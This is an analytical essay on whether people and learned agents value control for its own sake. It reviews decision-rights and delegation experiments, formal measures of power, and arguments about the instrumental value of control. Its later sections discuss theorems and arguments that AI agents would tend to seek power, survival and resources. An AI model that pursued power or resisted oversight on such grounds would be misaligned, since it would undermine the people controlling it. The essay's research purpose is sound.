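Evolution could also have produced a preference for control. If ancestors who sought control left more descendants, people today might be born wanting it. As with cached value, the preference would exist because control was useful in the past, but it was useful to the person's ancestors rather than to the person.

People presumably like sweetness because sugar fed their ancestors, but a child doesn't enjoy a sweet as a means to calories and would go on enjoying sweets that had none. It makes sense to call this liking intrinsic because it doesn't depend on any further reward to the child, past or future. An evolved liking for control would be intrinsic for the same reason.

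However, evolution might supply only a starting value, a high initial V for choosing that experience then revises through the learning rule above. With an α of 0.1, a learner would lose over 99% of this value after 50 choices that brought no benefit. It would behave like a cached value in every test, although it doesn't come from the person's own rewards. Alternatively, a person could be born with a bonus that is added to *r* with every choice, as in the bonus model of free choice, and that experience would never reduce.

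Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, speculate that choosing may itself have become rewarding because it has so often gone together with reward. They also suggest that it may be adaptive to take extra pleasure in things one obtained oneself, because a person can repeat her own successful action but doesn't learn from a gift how to get another.

Economists generally use "intrinsic value" for any value that a decision has beyond its payoff in the experiment, including cached value. Their measurements are therefore best read as upper limits on intrinsic value in the stricter sense, which excludes cached value.

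### The price of a decision right

Economists call the authority to make a decision a decision right. Its intrinsic value is hard to measure because the person who holds it usually also gets a better outcome. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a two-part method that separates this value from the value of the better outcome. Participants don't know that the two parts are connected.

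In the first part, a "principal" and an "agent" each choose one of two risky projects and how much effort to put into it. An effort of 60 means a 60% chance of success, and more effort costs more. Only one player's decision counts, and only that player pays for the effort. The principal holds the decision right but names a minimum effort. If the agent has chosen at least that much, the agent's decision counts instead.

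She should set the minimum at the point where she doesn't mind who decides. With a higher minimum she may keep a decision she would rather have handed over, and with a lower one she may hand over a decision she would rather have kept. The best minimum doesn't depend on what she thinks the agent will actually do, so mistrust of agents can't inflate it.

In one version of the game, the principal's favourite project pays her 220 points if it succeeds and the agent's favourite pays her 190. Failure pays her 100. If she keeps control and chooses an effort of 60, which costs 36 points, she earns 136 on average, the same as if she delegates to an agent who chooses an effort of 40. If she cared only about her average earnings, she would therefore set the agent's minimum effort at 40.

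Suppose she sets it at 60 instead. Delegating at that point would earn her 154 on average, yet she treats that as no better than keeping control and earning 136. The decision right is therefore worth 18 points to her.

The method needs its second part because few people care only about average payoffs. Each principal now sees lotteries built from her own answers, two for each game. One has the chances and payoffs of keeping control, and the other has those of delegating at her minimum, but neither gives her a decision to make or delegate. She names the smallest certain payment she would accept instead of each lottery. Dislike of risk affects both amounts, and both lotteries also pay another participant, so concern for that person's earnings can't explain a gap between the amounts.

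Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of their participants valued decision rights beyond their instrumental benefit. In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) later calculated that the right to decide was worth an average of 27 points in Bartling and colleagues' Swiss sample.

This removes the usual economic reason for wanting control, which is that it brings higher payoffs. Some doubt remains about the measurement, because people name a limit in one part and a price in the other. Someone who habitually demands a little more than she needs from a subordinate would seem to value the decision right even if she did not. Ferreira and colleagues checked several alternative explanations of this kind in their own data, including preference reversals, in which people rank two things differently depending on how they are asked,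 and report that their results held.

### Betting on oneself

Outside such games, people may refuse to delegate because they think they are better at the job. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in *The Control Premium*, measured this belief. Participants previewed questions from their own quiz and from a partner's, and estimated their own and their partner's chances of answering correctly. They then chose one bet from each pair they were offered. One bet paid $20 if the participant got a particular question right, and the other paid $20 if the partner got a different question right.

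In the three main conditions, 86 people made 813 usable choices and bet on themselves 59.9% of the time. They would have done so 56.3% of the time if they had followed their own estimates, and 50% of the time if those estimates had also been accurate. Overconfidence therefore explains about two thirds of the excess over 50%. Owens and colleagues call the rest the control premium. It was larger when people's estimates of their own and the other person's chances were within ten percentage points of each other. In those cases, people bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with the 53.8% that their estimates implied.

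On average, participants gave up between $0.62 and $1.19 of expected earnings to bet on themselves, or 8% to 15% of what the bets typically earned. The lower figure comes from a cautious method that assumes people place no premium on betting on themselves unless their choices contradict their own estimates. By that method, 45 of the 69 people with consistent preferences had no premium, 18 had a positive one and six preferred to bet on their partner. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues report that in a 2014 article by Owens and colleagues, people bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, while their estimates implied a rate of 56.4%.

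The design controls for overconfidence, and for risk attitudes because both bets pay $20 or nothing. But people also know less about a partner than about themselves, and may dislike the vaguer bet. To test this, Owens and colleagues gave some participants the partner's score on an earlier quiz, the partner's own estimate and the share of earlier participants who had got the question right. When they pooled participants' choices, the premium was 4.4 percentage points without this information and 0.4 with it. When they estimated the premium person by person, it was 1.8 points without the information and 5.8 with it. They conclude that the premium is separate from a dislike of vagueness, but these mixed results from 26 people don't support that conclusion.

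Participants' estimates of their chances of answering correctly may be biased. Owens and colleagues rewarded honest estimates with a common technique in which a computer draws a random probability. If the participant's estimate is higher than the draw, she wins the prize by answering correctly. If not, she gets a lottery that pays with the drawn probability. Someone who cares only about winning should give her true estimate. But someone who thinks she has a 60% chance and prefers to win by her own efforts might say 71%. If the draw is 65%, she then relies on what she thinks is a 60% chance instead of getting a lottery with a 65% chance.

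Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022) studied this distortion in *Belief elicitation when more than money matters*. In a working-paper version, they estimated that a wish for control leads people to report beliefs about themselves 18% higher than their true ones, and that at least 68% of apparent overconfidence is deliberate overreporting. If so, Owens and colleagues attributed too much to overconfidence and too little to control, a bias they had suspected.

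But the bets involve a different kind of control from decision rights. A participant who bets on herself doesn't get to make any more decisions. Her pay depends on her performance, which she may enjoy as a test of her ability. The bet also gives her a reason to try harder on that question, so her real chance of success may be higher than she estimated earlier.

### Turning down a better advisor

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues used a task that involved no skill. Their 50 participants spent 120 trials choosing between pairs of shapes, looking for rules that might make some shapes better. There were no such rules, and everyone won half the time. A correct choice earned £10 in one block and avoided a £10 loss in the other.

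On another 120 trials, participants saw a computer program's success rate and fee, then either chose a shape themselves or let the program choose. The program was the better option on half of the trials, but participants used it on only about 29%. They turned it down on 47% to 48% of the trials where it was better and accepted it on about 5% of those where it was worse.

In the gain block, choosing alone was worth £5, but the average participant was indifferent between that and using the program only when the program was worth £8.15. Overconfidence explained some of that gap, since people thought they picked correctly 57% of the time. After adjusting for this, the researchers put the premium at £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses. These figures may be slightly low, because the researchers undervalued the programs a little by subtracting the whole fee, which participants paid only if the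 program was right.

On average, participants accurately estimated how well they had delegated, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that participants knew they were paying for control. But the averages don't show that anyone knew this on a given trial, and estimated accuracy correlated only modestly with real accuracy (r = 0.27 for gains and 0.38 for losses).

The design rules out overconfidence about one's own choices and, because the advisors were programs, a wish to avoid another person's interference as explanations, but it doesn't rule out distrust of the stated success rates. Delegating may also have been duller than choosing, because participants who delegated had to watch a message for two seconds while the program "chose".

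In the loss block, choosing shapes had cost people £5 a trial on average, so a cached value of choosing learned during the task should have made them less willing to choose. They kept control just as often as in the gain block, which is evidence against a cached value learned in the laboratory, but not against one that participants had learned before the experiment.

DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues report in *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* that having a choice made people more satisfied with their gains but not with their losses. People may keep control over losses even though it doesn't make them feel better.

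### Self-reliance, power or independence

A principal who keeps the right to decide avoids being subject to someone else's decision and also gains power over what the other person earns. Ferreira and colleagues repeated Bartling and colleagues' experiment with students in France and Japan. Depending on the version, a principal who delegated handed the decision to a person, to a computer program acting for a person who had no say, or to a program with no other person involved.

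| Who decides after delegation | Possible motives | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Self-reliance, power, independence | 41 points | 19 points |
| A program acting for a person | Self-reliance, power | 42 | 31 |
| A program alone | Self-reliance | 37 | 41 |

The numbers are the average value of the decision right for 274 principals, adjusted for characteristics such as gender and cognitive ability. In France, 100 points were worth €2.50. Subtracting the second row from the first gives the value of independence, and subtracting the third from the second gives the value of power. Neither value was clearly different from zero in either country, and both were negative in Japan. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the only significant motive is self-reliance, the wish to carry out one's own decision.

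The experiment shows that people value the right to decide even when nobody else is involved. It is weaker evidence that independence and power don't matter, because each estimate compares separate groups of about 40 to 60 people. The self-reliance estimate is also more exposed to bias in the method. A bias that is the same in all three versions cancels out when one row is subtracted from another, but it stays in the bottom row, which is the self-reliance estimate. For example, a haggler who demands too much from a person may also demand too much from a program, and Ferreira and colleagues' method would count this as self-reliance.

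Experiments have given conflicting results on independence. Ferreira and colleagues contrast their results with those of Neri and Rommeswinkel, who used a different design and found that independence mattered but power and freedom of choice did not. *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), a doctoral thesis, links the value people place on decision rights to a preference for self-determination and, when they face losses, to a dislike of interference.

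The best evidence comes from a simpler method published in 2026. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp had 1,422 people online make ten choices between lotteries, and used these to find, for each person, two lotteries they liked equally. They then measured how much each person would pay to choose between the two instead of having someone else choose. Because the person likes both equally, choosing can't get them a better lottery.

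On average, people would pay 5.0% of the lottery's expected value to choose for themselves. But only 53.8% would pay to choose, while 19.1% would pay nothing either way and 27.1% would pay to have someone else choose. The method depends on finding two lotteries that a person likes equally, which is difficult when people choose erratically. Among the 49% whose choices were highly consistent, the average was 5.6%, and the researchers estimate that any better outcomes from choosing could have been worth less than 1% to them.

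When the alternative was a coin toss instead of a person, the average premium fell by half but remained above zero. This suggests that people care both about choosing and about not having somebody else choose for them, contrary to Ferreira and colleagues' finding. The premium was also unrelated to scores on questionnaires about locus of control and desire for control, so people's beliefs about control may be a poor predictor of how much they would pay for it.

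### What the designs leave open

Participants in these experiments are told the odds or asked what they believe, and in most of the experiments they don't see results until they have made all their decisions. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues didn't show outcomes in the delegation task. Owens and colleagues' participants placed their bets before taking the quiz, and Ferreira and colleagues' principals saw no results until the end. Withholding results keeps people's beliefs from shifting during the experiment, but it also prevents extinction, because people can't unlearn a stored value for control if they never see what control brought them.

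A better experiment would first create a cached value. For several hours, one group would win 70% of the time when they chose and 50% when a computer chose, while a second group would have the reverse. Then all choices would win half the time for hundreds of trials, with results shown. If the first group initially wanted control more in this phase, part of the preference would be cached, and the speed at which the groups converged would show how fast such a value fades. If both groups then settled on a lasting preference for choosing, it would either be intrinsic or come from a much longer history. In Sullivan-Toole and colleagues' blaster game, illusory choices seemed to motivate players only after they had also had real ones, which may mean the preference is partly learned.

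Until someone runs such an experiment, a cached value from everyday life could explain any preference for control in the designs below. The last column lists the other remaining explanations.

| Design | Rules out | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rights priced with matching lotteries (Bartling and colleagues) | Better pay, risk attitudes, concern for the other's pay | Asking for too high a minimum out of habit |
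| Bets on oneself or a partner (Owens and colleagues) | Overconfidence, risk attitudes | Dislike of vague odds, extra effort, enjoying the test |
| Shapes with computer advisors (Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues) | Overconfidence, avoiding other people's interference | Distrust of the advisors, boredom |
| Programs in place of people (Ferreira and colleagues) | Power or independence as the only motive | A bias common to all versions |
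| Two equally liked lotteries (Freundt and colleagues) | A better outcome from choosing | Dislike of having others choose, for about half the premium |
| Self-play against auto-play (Mistry and Liljeholm) | A liking for variety | Planning for changing payoffs |
| Free choice at certain reward (Munuera and colleagues) | Amplified learning from good surprises | A habit of repeating choices |
| Choices between menus (Kreps) | Caring only about a known favourite | Uncertainty about future tastes |

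## The argument that valuing control is an efficient heuristic

Paying extra to pick one of several identical bags of fruit is a waste of money. But a general liking for control could still be worth having if control usually helps and the liking costs little. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives good results without much calculation. Bown and colleagues explained the lure of choice with a rule of this kind, and Salge and colleagues' corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, makes a similar point. The full argument that valuing control is an efficient heuristic has five steps:

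1. Agents only partly know what they will want in the future.
2. More control raises what an agent can achieve on average, across all the things it might want.
3. Working out this benefit by planning for every possible goal takes too much time and effort.
4. A direct reward for having control is a cheap substitute for that planning.
5. Evolution or learning would therefore tend to give agents such a reward.

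### What extra options are worth

Suppose a traveller must choose between two roads before she knows what she will need. One leads to a single village. The other leads to a crossroads, where she will learn how much each of the three villages beyond it is worth to her that day. The values are independent, and any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

On average, the single village is worth 0.5 and the best of three is worth 0.75. This is because three random points divide the range from 0 to 1 into four gaps that are equal on average, and the highest point has three of those gaps below it. With *n* villages, the best is worth n/(n + 1) on average.

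| Villages beyond the crossroads | Average value of the best | Gain from the last one added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

The three-village crossroads is therefore worth a detour that lowers her payoff by up to 0.25, and each additional village adds less value. As with a menu of drinks, the gain depends on her learning what she wants before she has to choose. It also depends on the villages' values varying independently. If she only needs a bed, and every village has equally good beds, the crossroads is worth no more than the single village.

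The benefit shrinks as she becomes more certain of her goal. Suppose the single road leads to a harbour, and the crossroads leads to the same harbour and two villages. She will need to reach exactly one of the three, and reaching it is worth 1 to her. If she is certain to need the harbour, the extra villages add nothing. If she is 90% sure, they add 0.10 on average. Giving up 0.25 for them is worthwhile only if she is less than 75% sure.

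In most experiments on free choice, people knew they wanted points or money, and many still preferred to choose. The heuristic could explain this if people also apply it where it doesn't help. That is plausible, but the same reasoning could explain almost any preference for useless control, so the argument needs support from outside those experiments.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of average into a measure of how much a state lets an agent achieve. They call it POWER:

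POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × average over R of [V\*_R(s) − R(s)].

The reward function R represents a goal by giving every state a number. V\*_R(s) is the total reward an agent would collect from state *s* onwards if it acted optimally for that goal. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures patience. A reward *t* steps away counts for γ to the power *t* of its full value. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for being in *s*, and the factor at the front turns the total into an average per step.

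If the traveller can stay in whichever village she picks and receives its value at every step, her crossroads has a POWER of 0.75 no matter how patient she is, compared with 0.5 for a dead end.

POWER also depends on how easily an agent can use its options. If the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, its POWER is 0.67. If it can stay where it is but must leave the neighbouring state after each visit, its POWER is 0.61 when γ is 0.5.

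POWER averages over goals that the agent doesn't have yet, as does Modirshanechi and colleagues' readiness for an unannounced goal. Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment partly because it needs no fixed horizon. In one of their examples, a state's *n*-step empowerment keeps changing as *n* alternates between odd and even.

The two measures also assign different values to extra options. Going from one village to two adds 1 bit of empowerment, and so does going from 100 to 200. But the first change adds 0.17 to what the traveller can expect to achieve, and the second adds 0.005. A fixed reward per bit would therefore make her greatly overvalue her hundredth option or greatly undervalue her second.

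### Which action is best for most goals

Turner and colleagues' main results concern how often an action is best, not how much it is worth. Suppose the single road leads to one village and the crossroads leads to three, and the four villages are worth 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in some order. The single road is best in the 6 of 24 possible orders where it leads to the 0.9 village, and the crossroads is best in the other 18.

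The crossroads would win this vote with any four different values. In any order where the single road is best, swapping its village's value with that of the first village beyond the crossroads makes the crossroads best. Each order that favours the single road is therefore matched by one that favours the crossroads, and the crossroads is also best when the highest value is in either of the other two villages.

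The general theorems compare whole futures instead of villages. They apply when the futures available after one action contain a copy of those available after another, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns every future in the smaller set into one in the larger. In that case, at least as many of the possible rearrangements of a goal's rewards among the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller. One version covers agents that care only about their average reward in the very long run, so it compares where they could end up and ignores how they get there.

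Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, a game in which ghosts hunt the player through a maze. A player caught by a ghost stays in a single "game over" state forever, while a player who survives has thousands of other possible long-run futures. Avoiding the ghosts is therefore best for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score.

The copy has to be exact. If each road from the crossroads had a 1% chance of ending in a ditch, no swapping of labels would make their futures match those of the single road. The theorem would then not apply, although the crossroads would still be better for most goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events cause this problem.

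Ignoring the journey also leaves out the effect of delay. If the crossroads adds one step to the trip, its average value falls from 0.75 to 0.75γ, where γ is the discount factor. That is more than the single road's 0.5 only when γ is above two thirds, so a traveller with a lower γ should take the single road.

Turner and colleagues show that the action leading to more POWER is not always best for most goals. In one small environment, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 0.75 and another to a state with 0.67, but the second action is best for two thirds of randomly drawn reward functions. Going to the higher-POWER state is usually a detour, which an agent that always sought POWER would keep taking. POWER is an average across goals, so a minority of goals that gain a lot can outweigh a majority that lose a little.

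### Which goals to average over

These results depend on giving equal weight to every rearrangement of a goal. Suppose a single road leads home and a crossroads leads to three villages. If a traveller could want to reach any of these four places, the crossroads is the better choice for three of the four goals. But if she needs to go home on six evenings out of ten and to one of the villages on the other four, the single road gets her where she wants to go 60% of the time and the crossroads only 40%.

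Turner and colleagues make the same point. POWER depends on the assumed distribution of goals, and if the only goal is to be at a dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. They also note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice. Evolution need not have weighted all goals equally, because it could favour control over things that ancestors often needed. However, a reward tuned in this way would favour control over food, shelter and other people rather than control in general.

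Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents complete ignorance about goals as a symmetric probability distribution, in which any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as the same values in a different order. He concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but that options can't always be ranked by how much power, or control, they give without knowing something about the goals.

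For example, suppose there are seven possible outcomes, A to G. In one room, a person can choose A or B and get it for certain. In another, she can try for C, D, E or F, but each attempt ends in G half the time. If one outcome is a prize and she learns which before choosing, she gets it 29% of the time in the first room and 36% in the second. If one is a disaster instead, she can always avoid it in the first room but suffers it 7% of the time in the second. Even when every outcome is equally likely to be the prize or the disaster, which room gives more control depends on whether she mostly faces prizes or disasters.

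A thing can also help with most goals without agents pursuing it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes this distinction while criticising predictions about AI systems. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The later steps of the heuristic argument have to explain how something useful comes to be something that agents want.

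### Whether the shortcut is cheap

Planning for unknown goals takes a lot of computation. To calculate the POWER of a state exactly, an agent has to find the best plan for every goal it might have and then average the results. In small tasks, though, people seem to manage something similar. Liljeholm's planning model explained choices between gambling rooms better than a reward for divergence did, so people don't always need a shortcut.

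But measuring control can take as much computation as planning, for example if an agent calculates its empowerment by checking every sequence of actions. A reward for control saves computation only if it responds to simple cues, such as the number of visible options, whether the agent or somebody else made the choice, or whether the world changed just after the agent acted.

Simple cues also lead to mistakes. They might explain why students reported as much control over four identical options as over two different ones, and why people in the free-choice experiment still wanted to choose when the computer often swapped the image they had picked. These findings are consistent with a low-effort substitute for a fuller calculation, but they don't show that people use it to save effort.

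Ordinary learning can also lead the traveller to favour control with little computation. If she adjusts a stored value for each road by prediction error after each trip, the crossroads will settle at around 0.75 and the single road at around 0.5. These values average over the goals she has actually had, so she gets much of the benefit of POWER without calculating it or having a separate reward for control. However, she has to try a road several times first, whereas a built-in reward for control would draw her to an unfamiliar crossroads on the first day. If she extends what she has learned to anything that offers a choice, she will have a stored value for choosing, which could also lead her to value choosing at the stall with the sealed bags.

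Giving people a distracting second task could help to show whether they value control through planning or through a shortcut. If they want control because they have worked out that their goals may change, they should want it less when the second task takes up the attention they need for planning. Distraction should not weaken the effect of a built-in reward or a cached value, and might even strengthen it.

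### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked what reward evolution or a designer should build into a learner. They distinguish fitness, which is what evolution or the designer ultimately wants, from reward, which is what the learner tries to get. The best built-in reward function is

r\* = argmax_r E[F(h)],

where *h* is the history of the agent's life when it learns from reward function *r*, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E averages over the environments the agent might be born into. A reward that simply equals fitness is always among the candidates, so the best one can't do worse, but it can do much better.

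In one simulation, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step on which it was not hungry, and water added nothing. But a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after each drink there was a 10% chance at every step that thirst would return. The corners varied from one life to another, so every agent had to learn its own way around. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions and found that this one led to the most eating:

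| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Just eaten | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row mattered most. In that row, the reward was 0.04 lower per step when the agent was thirsty, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on food alone also penalised thirst. Results depended heavily on the size of the penalty and were best at 0.04. Agents with much stronger incentives to drink spent far less time thirsty, but they didn't eat often enough.

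Like the water, control could be useful only for getting something else but still worth rewarding for its own sake, in the right amount. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a second simulation that is closer to control. Agents lived with two boxes that could contain food, and in one condition there was no food for the first 10,000 of their 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized hungry agents less for opening a box than for doing anything else. Agents with this reward opened boxes throughout the foodless period, so they knew what to do when food arrived. Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more, so they ate less.

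These results support the idea that a good built-in reward can favour something that is only indirectly useful. They don't show that it would favour control in general. The candidate rewards in the box simulation depended only on hunger and on whether the boxes were open, so the simulation didn't test any general measure of control.

The advantage also comes from the agents' limitations. Singh and colleagues argue that an agent with enough time and a good enough learning method would do as well with fitness as its only reward, and that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to make up for limited time and learning ability. They cite a similar argument by Samuelson and Swinkels that people who fully understood how the world works would do best to want only descendants, but others are better off also wanting food and sex. A reward for control should therefore matter less to agents that can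 plan well.

Finding a good reward function also takes computation. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe the earlier results as "weak mitigation" of limited computing power, meaning that helpful reward functions exist. Finding one by trying 54,000 candidates is unlikely to save computation. Evolution can spread the search over many generations, but a single learner can't. The search argument therefore better supports evolution as the source of a reward for control, while a learner is more likely to end up with a cached value.

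Singh and colleagues also argue that evolution did build in rewards for exploring and handling things. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that it leads to food. The chance to explore also keeps its appeal without further pairing with food, whereas rewards learned through such pairing fade. Some hungry rats would rather explore a new space than eat. This is good evidence that cached value doesn't fully explain exploration, but an animal could explore because it likes new things, without caring about control.

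### Where a reward for control goes wrong

In the simplest case, a reward for control misleads an agent because some of the outcomes it can reach are useless. If two of the three villages beyond the crossroads are always deserted, the crossroads is worth only 0.5, but an agent that counts distinct outcomes would still value it as if all three villages were useful.

Considering more options can also take more attention. Suppose inspecting each village reduces the traveller's payoff by 0.05. If she inspects every village before choosing, three or four villages are worth a net 0.60 to her, one is worth 0.45, and ten are worth only 0.41. She could inspect three of the ten and ignore the rest, so the extra villages harm her only if she feels obliged to consider them all.

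Some options are impossible to find. Turner and colleagues note that some way of choosing lottery tickets would pick the winner, but that this doesn't give people the power to win. They compare two states. In the first, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In the second, one action out of an astronomical number leads to a third outcome, another leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. If outcome values are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, POWER is 0.67 for the first state and 0.75 for the second, but an agent that will never find the two rare actions can expect only 0.5 from the second state.

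Turner and colleagues therefore propose a version of POWER based on the best course of action the agent knows about, not the best that exists. By this measure, the woman at the raffle would gain nothing from reaching into the box, because she can't tell a winning ticket from a losing one. A heuristic that rewarded her anyway would count the number of tickets as control.

Whole environments can be uncontrollable as well. Suppose the detour to a crossroads reduces a traveller's reward by 0.10, and at some crossroads a guide sends travellers to a village at random. A traveller who always takes the detour has a net gain of 0.15 where she can choose and a loss of 0.10 where she can't, so the habit benefits her on average only if she can choose at more than 40% of crossroads. A fixed reward for control would evolve only in creatures whose surroundings were controllable often enough. An estimate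 of controllability would make the reward more useful by switching it off where the creature has no control.

Curiosity is an alternative heuristic to valuing control, and it performed best in the most dramatic of Singh and colleagues' simulations. An agent on a three-by-three grid looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. Each time it ate one, another appeared out of sight at the end of a different corridor. The agent planned ahead but assumed that only what it currently saw mattered, so it expected worms where it had found them before. Singh and colleagues made some agents curious by giving them a bonus for actions they had not recently taken in a given square.

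| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Eating plus a large novelty bonus | 408.7 |

Agents rewarded only for eating mostly got stuck, and did far worse than agents that wandered at random. The best reward function weighted the novelty bonus almost seven times as heavily as eating. The agent gained no control over where worms appeared, so a reward for control would have given it little reason to try a different corridor.

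Singh and colleagues' method could compare the two shortcuts if the candidate rewards included a bonus for novelty and one for control. The novelty bonus should do better where the surroundings keep changing without the agent seeing it, as the worms did. The control bonus should do better where the agent knows its surroundings but its needs change. For example, the traveller already knows the roads, but the crossroads is still worth 0.25 more to her on every trip.

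## Would learned AI agents come to value control?

The simulated foragers that ate the most had a built-in reward for something besides eating. Their designers found that reward by trial and error. Similarly, a designer could give a learned agent (an AI system whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules) a reward for control. Training on many different goals might also leave such an agent with a cached value for control, because control kept helping it reach those goals. A language model, which learns to predict the next word from an enormous amount of human writing, might pick up people's liking for control from that writing.

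An agent can also seek control without valuing it for its own sake, because control helps it achieve its other goals. Much of the debate about AI and power concerns this possibility. It also makes it harder to detect whether an agent values control itself, since both kinds of agent would often act the same way.

### Control as a means to other goals

Tarsney imagines an agent that always takes the course of action with the highest expected value, watched by someone who knows nothing about its goals. He treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about.

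In the simplest comparison, one situation allows everything another does and more. The agent is more likely to choose the larger situation, because the extra possibilities may help and it can ignore them if they don't. Tarsney proves that if the larger situation extends the agent's range in every direction, an agent with any preferences will almost certainly choose it, and will accept some risk to do so. Suppose a resource would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal from 60% to 80%, whatever the goal is, but trying to get the resource might leave the agent with no chance. The agent should try if the risk of that is below 25%, because 75% of 80% is 60%.

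Tarsney uses these results to support the familiar claims that agents with very different goals would want to survive and to gather information. He finds the case for acquiring resources a little weaker. But real choices rarely take this form, because most open some possibilities and close others.

Many of those choices can't be ranked by power, like the two rooms whose ranking depended on whether a person mostly faced prizes or disasters. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can always predict which option an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

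The argument is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of near-absolute power, which is the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would be attractive whatever the agent's goal. The argument is much less useful in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out a quiet life. Tarsney also allows that an agent might dislike seeking power, and he doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. Training shapes those goals, so predicting what an agent will do requires evidence about what training produces.

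Tarsney's agent has a single ranking of outcomes, which he acknowledges is a substantive assumption. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that real-world intelligence instead relies on many partly independent values, which organisms acquired through natural selection. An animal spits out a bitter berry because of the taste, without calculating its overall prospects. A person eats freely when she is hungry and remembers her diet when she is less hungry. Heylighen argues that an intelligent agent would need this flexibility, so it would not put everything else second to one goal and seek power to achieve it. He adds that no computer could plan for every possible obstacle.

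People are a problem for this argument because they have the plural values that Heylighen describes, yet on average they still pay to choose. Plural values may limit the liking for control, but they evidently don't prevent it. And if an agent can't plan for every obstacle, it has more use for the shortcut that the efficiency argument proposes, a crude general liking for control.

### Rewarding control directly

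A designer might reward an agent for control to give it something to learn from before it first earns the task's own reward. Many tasks give that reward only at the end, so an agent that starts by acting at random may take a very long time to find out what earns it.

Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, tried this in small simulated mazes. Their agent trained two predictors of what it would see next, one that used its latest action and one that ignored it, much like the actor and spectator models. The bonus was how much better the first predictor did. The researchers multiplied this bonus by a constant that set how much control was worth, then added it to the maze's own reward.

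They compared this agent with one that got a novelty bonus and one that got no bonus. The table shows how many million steps each agent took, on average over ten training runs, before it first solved several mazes in a row. A run that never succeeded counted as ten million steps.

| Maze | No bonus | Novelty bonus | Control bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three connected rooms | 6.7 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Key and locked door | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
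| Corridor with a key behind a door | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

In the three rooms, the control bonus made learning about ten times as fast, though the novelty bonus did even better. The control bonus made no clear difference in the second maze. In the third maze, the agent learned faster with the control bonus than without it (p = 0.041), but the researchers used one-sided tests and chose the direction after looking at the results. A two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.08.

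Massari and colleagues measured how quickly the agents learned and did not test whether they would give up a prize for more control. Still, while the bonus lasts, the agent is rewarded for control regardless of what else control brings, so the value is intrinsic in the same sense as an evolved liking. If the designers remove the bonus and continue training, only a cached value remains, and it should fade. If they stop training, the agent keeps whatever habits the bonus taught it.

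Designers can also reward an agent for increasing someone else's control. The AI assistant that learned to increase a person's empowerment in the cooking game should seek control for itself only where that helps the person.

### Training on many goals

An agent could acquire a cached value for control without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer trains an agent on thousands of mazes with different prizes. In each maze, the agent loses 1 point for fetching a key and gains 10 points for reaching the prize behind the door that the key opens. The agent could learn to fetch the key when there is a door to open, or to always fetch keys. Both rules earn the same score in these mazes. Even if one maze in 20 had a key but no door, an agent that always fetched keys would lose an average of only 0.05 points per maze, so training would correct it only weakly.

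This route would work only if control increased reward in nearly all the training tasks and the exceptions were rare or hard to recognise. The agent would also have to store a value for control in general, because an agent that had only learned to value keys would not value a password.

POWER and similar measures support the idea that control would usually be useful, since extra options help with most goals, but they don't show that a network would learn to value control in general. An agent that can recognise what kind of task it faces would do better by seeking control only where it helps, and training should favour this if it includes enough tasks where control is useless. Singh and colleagues' point about built-in rewards also applies, because the better an agent can plan, the less it gains from valuing control in general.

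Extinction can reveal that a value is cached only if the agent keeps learning during the test. Heylighen notes that a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed after training. Its only new information is the text of the conversation so far. A cached value could therefore last as long as the model is in use, and a researcher who saw it persist couldn't conclude that it was intrinsic.

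Devaluation still works, because a researcher can tell the model that control has stopped being useful.

### Preferences learned from text

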